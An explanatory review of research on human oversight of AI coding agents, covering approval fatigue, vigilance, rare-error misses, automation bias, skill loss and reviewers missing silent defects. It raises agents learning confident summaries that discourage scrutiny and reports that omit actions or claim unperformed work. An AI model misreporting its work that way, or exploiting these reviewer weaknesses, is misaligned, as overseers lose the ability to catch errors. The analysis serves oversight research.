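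Practitioners' accounts fit this interpretation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people oversee agents by setting limits in advance, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards. People adjust their scrutiny to the risk of an action and the importance of the task, but time pressure also affects it and can make someone check less when the danger is just as great. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems should not treat it as a lasting preference.

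The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic gives in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they had wanted all along. The most experienced group is also unusual, because the study covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

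Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

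An increase from 5% to 9% is therefore decent evidence that experienced users are still paying attention to something. The study did not measure how many dangerous actions there were to catch, so we don't know whether these users catch as many as they would by approving each action. Interruption also comes too late for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked password.

The pattern may also differ in larger workflows. Anthropic studied tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

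Companies are now removing many of the approval prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, report that sessions in its coding agent Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often with an automatic reviewer than in manual mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Most of the experienced users in Anthropic's February study had begun under a default that required them to approve individual actions, which may have taught them what an agent's mistakes look like. New users start without that practice, so the study can't show whether they will interrupt as often.

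## Why does attention fail in repeated review?

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, but the data can't show why. Psychologists have spent decades studying why trained, well-meaning people miss things in radar rooms, X-ray clinics and cockpits, and have found several distinct causes. A remedy for one cause can fail to help with another, or even make it worse.

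### Long watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews searching for German submarines missed more and more radar signals as their flights went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a pointer that moved around a dial one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it took a double step, which participants had to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research, reports that accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 35 minutes.

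Rest works well against the decline in attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate it with a half-hour break, or even a telephone call during the session. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

In signal detection terms, people on a long watch mostly become stricter about what they report. Researchers disagree about whether their sensitivity (*d′*), the ability to tell signals from everything else, also falls. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that it usually did. Critics replied that the fall could be an artefact, because people in many of these tasks make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter, they catch fewer signals but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so the measured *d′* drops even though their ability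 hasn't changed. People may also stop looking for a while, which can produce similar numbers.

In Mackworth's clock test, the signal was a double step of the pointer that lasted only a moment. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection doesn't decline over time when the signals remain in view. The vigilance research therefore applies better to watching a run live, where new tool calls push older ones out of sight, than to reading a finished trace, where each line stays in place.

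The comparison is loose even for live monitoring. In several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Monitoring sixteen subagents is more like that task than like watching a single dial. The work of network security analysts, who have to find real attacks among mostly false alerts, may be a closer match. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their job as tedious and monotonous, which makes a similar decline plausible but does not measure one.

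### Rare errors

A well-rested reviewer with unlimited time can still miss errors because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays, with no time limit. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

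Experts do the same in their own jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

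The radiologists knew the second reading was a study, so rarity was not the only difference between the two readings. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, which is consistent with the radiologists becoming more willing to report a problem. But *d′*, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue, also rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so they may have become better at that too. With only 50 cancers, the increase in *d′* could be due to chance.

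The wider literature suggests that searchers miss rare targets because their criterion for reporting one shifts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the true average is lower. The researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

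When errors are rare, a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag them can make fewer mistakes overall. But this is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a command that deletes a database.

A break doesn't change how often errors occur, so there is little reason to expect it to remove this reluctance. Feedback helps on a long watch, but it can make the reluctance worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. An overseer who approves hundreds of commands and sees no harm follow gets much the same feedback.

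A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on how common that kind of error is, as well as how common errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who regularly finds small bugs in an agent's code might still overlook the one edit that weakens a password check.

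The rarity effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the effect, arguing that searchers who rarely find anything let their minds wander more often and miss targets when they do. If that is right, the rarity effect and the vigilance decrement have more in common than the usual account suggests.

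The rarity effect is more likely than the vigilance decrement to apply to finished work, because the images in these experiments stay on screen, as a trace does. This is still an analogy, since searchers look for an object, while a developer reading a trace has to work out whether a command made sense given everything before it. In most of the rare conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays. Dangerous commands are probably rarer than that in ordinary work, but flawed edits may be much more common, in which case the effect should be weaker.

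### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a declining response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Similar-looking warnings are enough to cause it, even when the session is short and the danger is common. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues recorded a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a security warning.

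In an online experiment from 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box in rapid succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), which describes this result, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether the problem persists at a more natural pace. They scanned people's brains as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week, and found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

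They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their own phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. Compliance fell much more slowly in another group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for instance by turning red or jiggling.

Hospital alerts, another often-cited example, provide mixed evidence. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the number of visits they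 handled made no difference, and in a smaller analysis of six new reminders, acceptance did not decline in the months after they were introduced.

Receiving too many uninformative alerts at once explains that pattern better than attention simply wearing off over time. As with approval rates for permission prompts, the data can't show whether the clinicians judged well.

Both explanations are reasons to show users fewer prompts, particularly fewer repeats. Of the research in this area, the warning studies apply most directly to agents, because a permission prompt is also a dialog box that asks the user to accept a risk. They apply much less to reading a trace, which may be repetitive but doesn't interrupt the reader with the same box every few seconds.

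### Trust in the machine

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't help if they assume the machine is right. An overseer who sees only one request a day can still approve it on trust, and may trust it more because infrequent requests make the system seem competent.

Automation bias is one form of misplaced trust, and another is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to notice when the system occasionally failed to respond. They caught about 82% of these failures when the system alternated between high and low reliability, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant.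 When watching the gauges was their only task, they were very good at catching failures in both conditions.

So the participants could see the failures, but they had other things to do and gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. A developer who answers email while an agent works is in a similar position, and taking a break would not change that.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students in a simulated cockpit accurate gauges, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

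In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

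The numbers come from cockpits and are not forecasts for agents, but people who use agents show the same behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated code as correct because it had passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. Agents also make checking harder. Skitka's students could compare the aid with a gauge at a glance, but a developer may have to read the trace for an hour to verify one sentence of a final report, so they have a stronger reason to take it on trust.

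### Lost practice

An overseer who is rested, undistracted and suspicious enough still needs to know what a mistake looks like. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people gradually lose this knowledge under automation. Her examples came from industrial plants, where engineers had automated the routine work and left people to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

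Bainbridge argued that people keep a skill by using it, so an operator who only monitors will lose the ability to run the process by hand. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which they can't do by monitoring alone. An operator who suddenly has to take over needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. The operator also needs more skill than before, because takeovers happen when something unusual has occurred. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first generation of operators who monitor a system could be misleadingly good, because they had learned the job by doing it manually.

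In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. If that pattern holds for software, a developer who delegates everything might still write a correct function but struggle to explain how the parts of the system fit together, and reviewing an agent's work mostly requires that understanding.

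Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt an answer, so they get worse at both. Beginners may never learn the task. Experts can also rely too much on an agent for work just outside their speciality, as when a developer uses one to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

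The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage scrutiny. This is a prediction based on how such training works, and the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

Their evidence on skill loss is suggestive but mostly indirect. It includes studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities, developers' own accounts of becoming less familiar with their code, and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of the work, not that they have lost the ability to do it.

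Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct measurement from colonoscopy, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods, and spotting growths by eye in real time is quite different from reviewing code.

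Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but we don't know how much skill people will lose, because nobody has yet followed the same overseers of agents for long enough.

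### What helps reviewers

Many attempts to improve the reviewer's performance have failed. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to improve people's search for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, making people answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only change that worked was giving people short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, followed by ordinary searching without feedback. People detected more targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made them more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, an account from the same line of research, reports some evidence that the method also works for airport screeners. An overseer could do something comparable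 by reviewing a batch of faulty agent runs before starting on real ones.

The evidence on forced pauses is mixed. Slower answers did not help in Wolfe's tests, but Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which delaying responses weakened the rarity effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Perhaps some searchers press "nothing there" out of habit and realise their mistake a moment later. A coding agent could give users time to catch such mistakes by waiting a few seconds after each approval, but this would not help a user who never read the command.

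Incentives can help people notice rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But how often a target appeared affected their performance more than the size of its reward.

Accountability has helped some people use automation more carefully, but not others. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a similar study, Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no difference, though pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more. Telling overseers that they are accountable may add little if they already believe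 it.

Training has a similarly uneven record. In another of Skitka's experiments, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no more likely to notice a problem the aid had not flagged. That is a serious limitation for agent work, where a route handler that no subagent examined may not appear in the final report. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

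Asking people to commit to a judgement first has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and the designs helped most among those who enjoy effortful thinking.

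Before opening an agent's diff, a developer might write down which files should change. This would take minutes and could expose an omission that the diff doesn't show. Predicting each of a thousand actions would be much harder, because the developer often has no independent idea of what the next command should be.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of prior commitment, along with breaks, job rotation, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. They don't estimate how much any of these measures would raise an agent overseer's catch rate. They also acknowledge a commercial obstacle, which Buçinca's experiment illustrates. Participants in that experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI.

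## Can people find the errors in a finished run?

A person reviewing a finished run can see the result and examine it for as long as they like, unlike someone answering a permission prompt. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers of finished work still miss about half of the errors that have no outward sign, and that they feel nearly as confident when they miss an error as when they find one.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

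*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who knew Python as they built six small functions with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. Participants could hand in a function only after it passed the check, but the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

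Participants fixed 28 of the experiment's 71 usable cases of a silent defect, or 39%. Nine of the 12 people who received a billing function that ignored refunds fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. The timetable code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it treated a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 as overlapping. The average could have been far higher or lower with other defects, so 39% is not a general catch rate for people who review code.

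Some conditions made errors easier to find than in ordinary work, while others gave participants less reason to look for them. Each task was a single short function, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so participants had little to read and met errors often. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious.

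### Where the reviews failed

The researchers reconstructed each of the 71 cases from the participant's messages, test runs and edits, and checked the video when an action was ambiguous. This let them see how far each review got.

| Stage of the review | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked the code beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
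| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without a test aimed at a particular requirement, which brings the total to 28.

The billing function shows why so many checks failed to reveal errors. It should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the defective version ignores refunds too. If a member paid $40 and later got a full refund, the total should be $0, but the defective version returns $40. Anyone who runs that case and knows the right answer will see the problem. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose it. A test of cancelled charges would pass because the defective version handles those correctly.

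In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Six of those participants relied on the required check alone, and 23 added only generic checks of the kind that would miss the refund error. In five more failures, the participant tested a plausible risk that was not the actual defect. In the other nine, the participant had revealing evidence on the screen. Five did not realise what it meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

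Most participants who missed a defect therefore appeared to be reviewing. Visible activity was even slightly misleading. When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two groups.

### What participants learned from failures

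After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in that first round and fixed 51% in the second. The share of cases with some extra checking barely changed, at about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The share with a relevant check also rose, from 50% to 63%, although that increase could be chance.

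This suggests that people can learn to check better within an hour or so. But every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant had also concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, developers rarely find out so quickly what they missed, and a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

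An obvious failure seems to have a much shorter effect. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one that failed its check, participants fixed 12 out of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 out of 11. A single success may have restored their trust in the agent. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before they had seen an obvious failure and 40% afterwards.

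### Confidence as a guide

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. The gap was only a little wider in the second round, after they had seen their own failures. Confidence also varied little with task difficulty. It averaged 4.5 for the billing function, where the catch rate was 75%, and 4.1 for the timetable function, where it was 8%.

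Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Part of this difference may be hindsight, because they gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect could make anyone feel thorough. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not necessarily spend longer or run more tests.

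A larger experiment found the same problem with confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, and developers use it to detect errors automatically. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

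The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.6. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect assertions, so the rarity of errors can't explain this poor performance.

One of the functions returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it kept the repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Both versions mention the right lists and sorting, so either will seem to match the description if a reader compares them loosely.

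Participants were no more accurate with an exact plain-English description of the assertion than with none. A description that left out one of the assertion's conditions made them less accurate than an exact one did, and more confident than no description did (4.25 compared with 3.99). People who review agents nearly always have plain-English explanations beside the work, usually written by the agent.

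### Whether a better display helps

A reviewer who can't find the right place to look might benefit from a better view of the agent's trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent interface where a participant believed a false log entry about a pizza order. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants in those runs noticed, but none of the three got to the right answer. Another participant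 saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive and hard to return to after looking away.

Participants may have noticed some of the problems behind these wrong answers but failed to get the agent to fix them. The second study tested reviewing alone. Participants received finished runs and had to decide whether each answer was correct, using the full trace and one of three new summaries.

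| View | What it displayed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

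The ranking could partly reflect which questions were easier, because each view came with different ones, and each figure for wrong answers rests on about 23 judgements. But participants' comments offer a plausible reason for the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, because a box for looking up a ticket price looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. The specification gave people particular claims to check, and checking them took longer.

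For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that readers can compare effects measured in different units. For two separate groups of measurements, the formula is

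*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread within the groups), and *J* is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations. Multiplying by the correction factor of 0.97 gives 0.65, and *g* is −0.65 because the time fell. This medium-sized gain applies only to errors that people found. Across all answers, the average time fell by 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

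Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), and participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the old one. They made 48 judgements with each interface, of which 35 were right with the old one and 37 with the new one. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole improvement. They must therefore have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface.

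When participants accepted a wrong answer, they did feel more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one (*g* = 0.85). With the new interface, they were also more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one, when their confidence averaged 4.2.

The study had only 12 participants, so all of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be a worthwhile improvement or a decline. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. Many participants also used a browser to do the task themselves, which was allowed and may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

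Still, misplaced confidence probably rose because the checklists followed the agent's own account. The researchers prepared them by hand, but if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The programmers who reran the supplied example had done much the same.

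### How people check agents at work

Experienced developers use similar shortcuts on the job. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as evidence of good work, and they also relied on passing tests, skimming, spot checks, and trust when they did not know the subject. The researchers consider these habits necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. The interviews can't show how many errors such shortcuts let through, but the experiments give some idea of which ones.

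A quick spot check can still have a clear purpose. Before releasing code, one developer looked at the name and inputs of every new function and asked whether each was needed. Another checked that the agent had not left important files out of its analysis. Checks like these can catch an unneeded function or a large omission, but they would not catch a necessary, well-named function that leaves out a refund.

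A passing result is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Perfect tests might in principle remove any need to look at the code, as one developer argued, but someone would still have to make sure that the tests cover every requirement. Most participants in the silent-defect experiment did not do this.

Reviewing an agent's work can be hardest when the agent is most useful, which is when it does work the user could not have done alone. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

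Some developers did read everything. One approved every line because colleagues would later make decisions that depended on knowing how the code worked. That standard takes a lot of work to maintain, since an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code. Developers told the researchers they felt they had to review the whole result again after each correction.

The computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed offers a better example of a purposeful check. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and the labels can't be trusted.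 Reading the plot takes seconds and requires knowing how flies walk, but not how the agent's code works.

Passi and Singh describe a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log had 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an average pace. For the fly task, Ryo's plot was a much quicker way than reading such a log to learn whether the analysis was on the right track.

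It could not expose every error, however. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, Python from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs, the lines still alternate and the plot looks normal, but each label describes the wrong moment. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know that such shifts occur and run a separate test for them.

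The laboratory also debated how much of the method to specify before a run, which is part of what Passi and Singh call steering. A short prompt lets the agent choose the method, and it may choose badly. A very detailed prompt takes a lot of work to write, and in a test of the agent's ability it may give away the solution. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more because the agent used more tokens.

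Writing requirements down in advance also lets the reviewer test them afterwards. In the earlier task where the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, an instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the error. Even if the agent had ignored it, the team could have checked whether the output contained a separate average for each fly.

### What successful reviewers did differently

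Successful reviewers in the silent-defect experiment usually tested a specific requirement in a way that could prove the code wrong. One reviewer noticed that the supplied example for a function that merged duplicate tags never mixed upper-case and lower-case letters. The reviewer tried a mixed example, and the function failed. When participants produced such evidence, they went on to fix 26 of 35 defects (74%). Without it, they fixed 2 of 36. Some of this difference is expected, because it is hard to fix a problem one has never seen, but it still shows that other kinds of checking contributed little.

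People tend not to look for such tests until they suspect an error, so an error that raises no doubt will probably go untested. Kaufman and colleagues asked another ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. When participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they had often worked through a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a doubt they already had. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

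Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. In the silent-defect experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and colleagues, who had more participants, found that neither programming experience nor expertise in Python predicted accuracy. These results may differ because general experience helps less than knowing what the particular piece of work should do, as Ryo did with the flies, but neither experiment tested this directly.

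Finding errors takes time as well. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair. The assertion experiment involved no repairs, because participants only had to give a verdict. They took 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one. They took about as long on correct assertions they judged rightly as on those they judged wrongly.

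More time is not enough if the reviewer spends it on the wrong checks. Participants spent longer on the timetable function than on the billing function (8.7 minutes compared with 6.1) but caught far fewer of its defects. Careful review is also hard to extend to a large workflow. If 100 subagents each wrote one small function, reviewing them at 10.8 minutes each would take 18 hours.

A good test doesn't always have to be repeated by hand, though. The developer who asked for missing authentication checks could write a short program that sends a request to every route without logging in and lists the ones that respond. This would test the requirement directly, and if the program got its routes from the application rather than the agent, it would also test those that no subagent had examined. The developer would still have to decide which of the routes that responded were meant to be public.

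## Can the agent's own report stand in for the trace?

A developer who can't read the whole trace will usually start with the agent's final report on its own work, which may be only a few sentences long. In it, the agent may leave out actions, claim work it never did, or describe the original plan when it did something else. It helps to measure these failures separately, because the amount of detail in a report doesn't show whether it is honest.

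### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with their logged tool calls in the SWE-chat collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched claims to actions and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log).

Omission is the share of a session's actions that the report doesn't mention. It averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that could be scored, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

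Some omission is unavoidable, because a report that covered all 59 actions would be about as long as the log and save the reader little time. The counting method also raises the omission rate. Each claim can match at most one action, so "I updated all 12 route handlers" counts as one mention even if it describes 12 edits. A report with four claims can therefore mention at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. The median report mentioned about 5%, so typical reports come close to the most that their length allows. The result shows how short reports are, but it is weak evidence that agents hide what they did.

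The researchers also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that occurred with the share of actual actions that were listed. A perfect list scores 1. The average was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the record. That may overstate the recovery, because a list with no wrong entries would score 0.2 if it covered only 11% of the actions. The lists also omitted which file the agent edited or which command it ran.

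Which actions a report omits matters more to an overseer than how many. The omission measure gives opening a file the same weight as deleting a database, so it can't show whether reports mention the few actions that are hard to undo. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is weak evidence of bad work.

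### Claims of work that never happened

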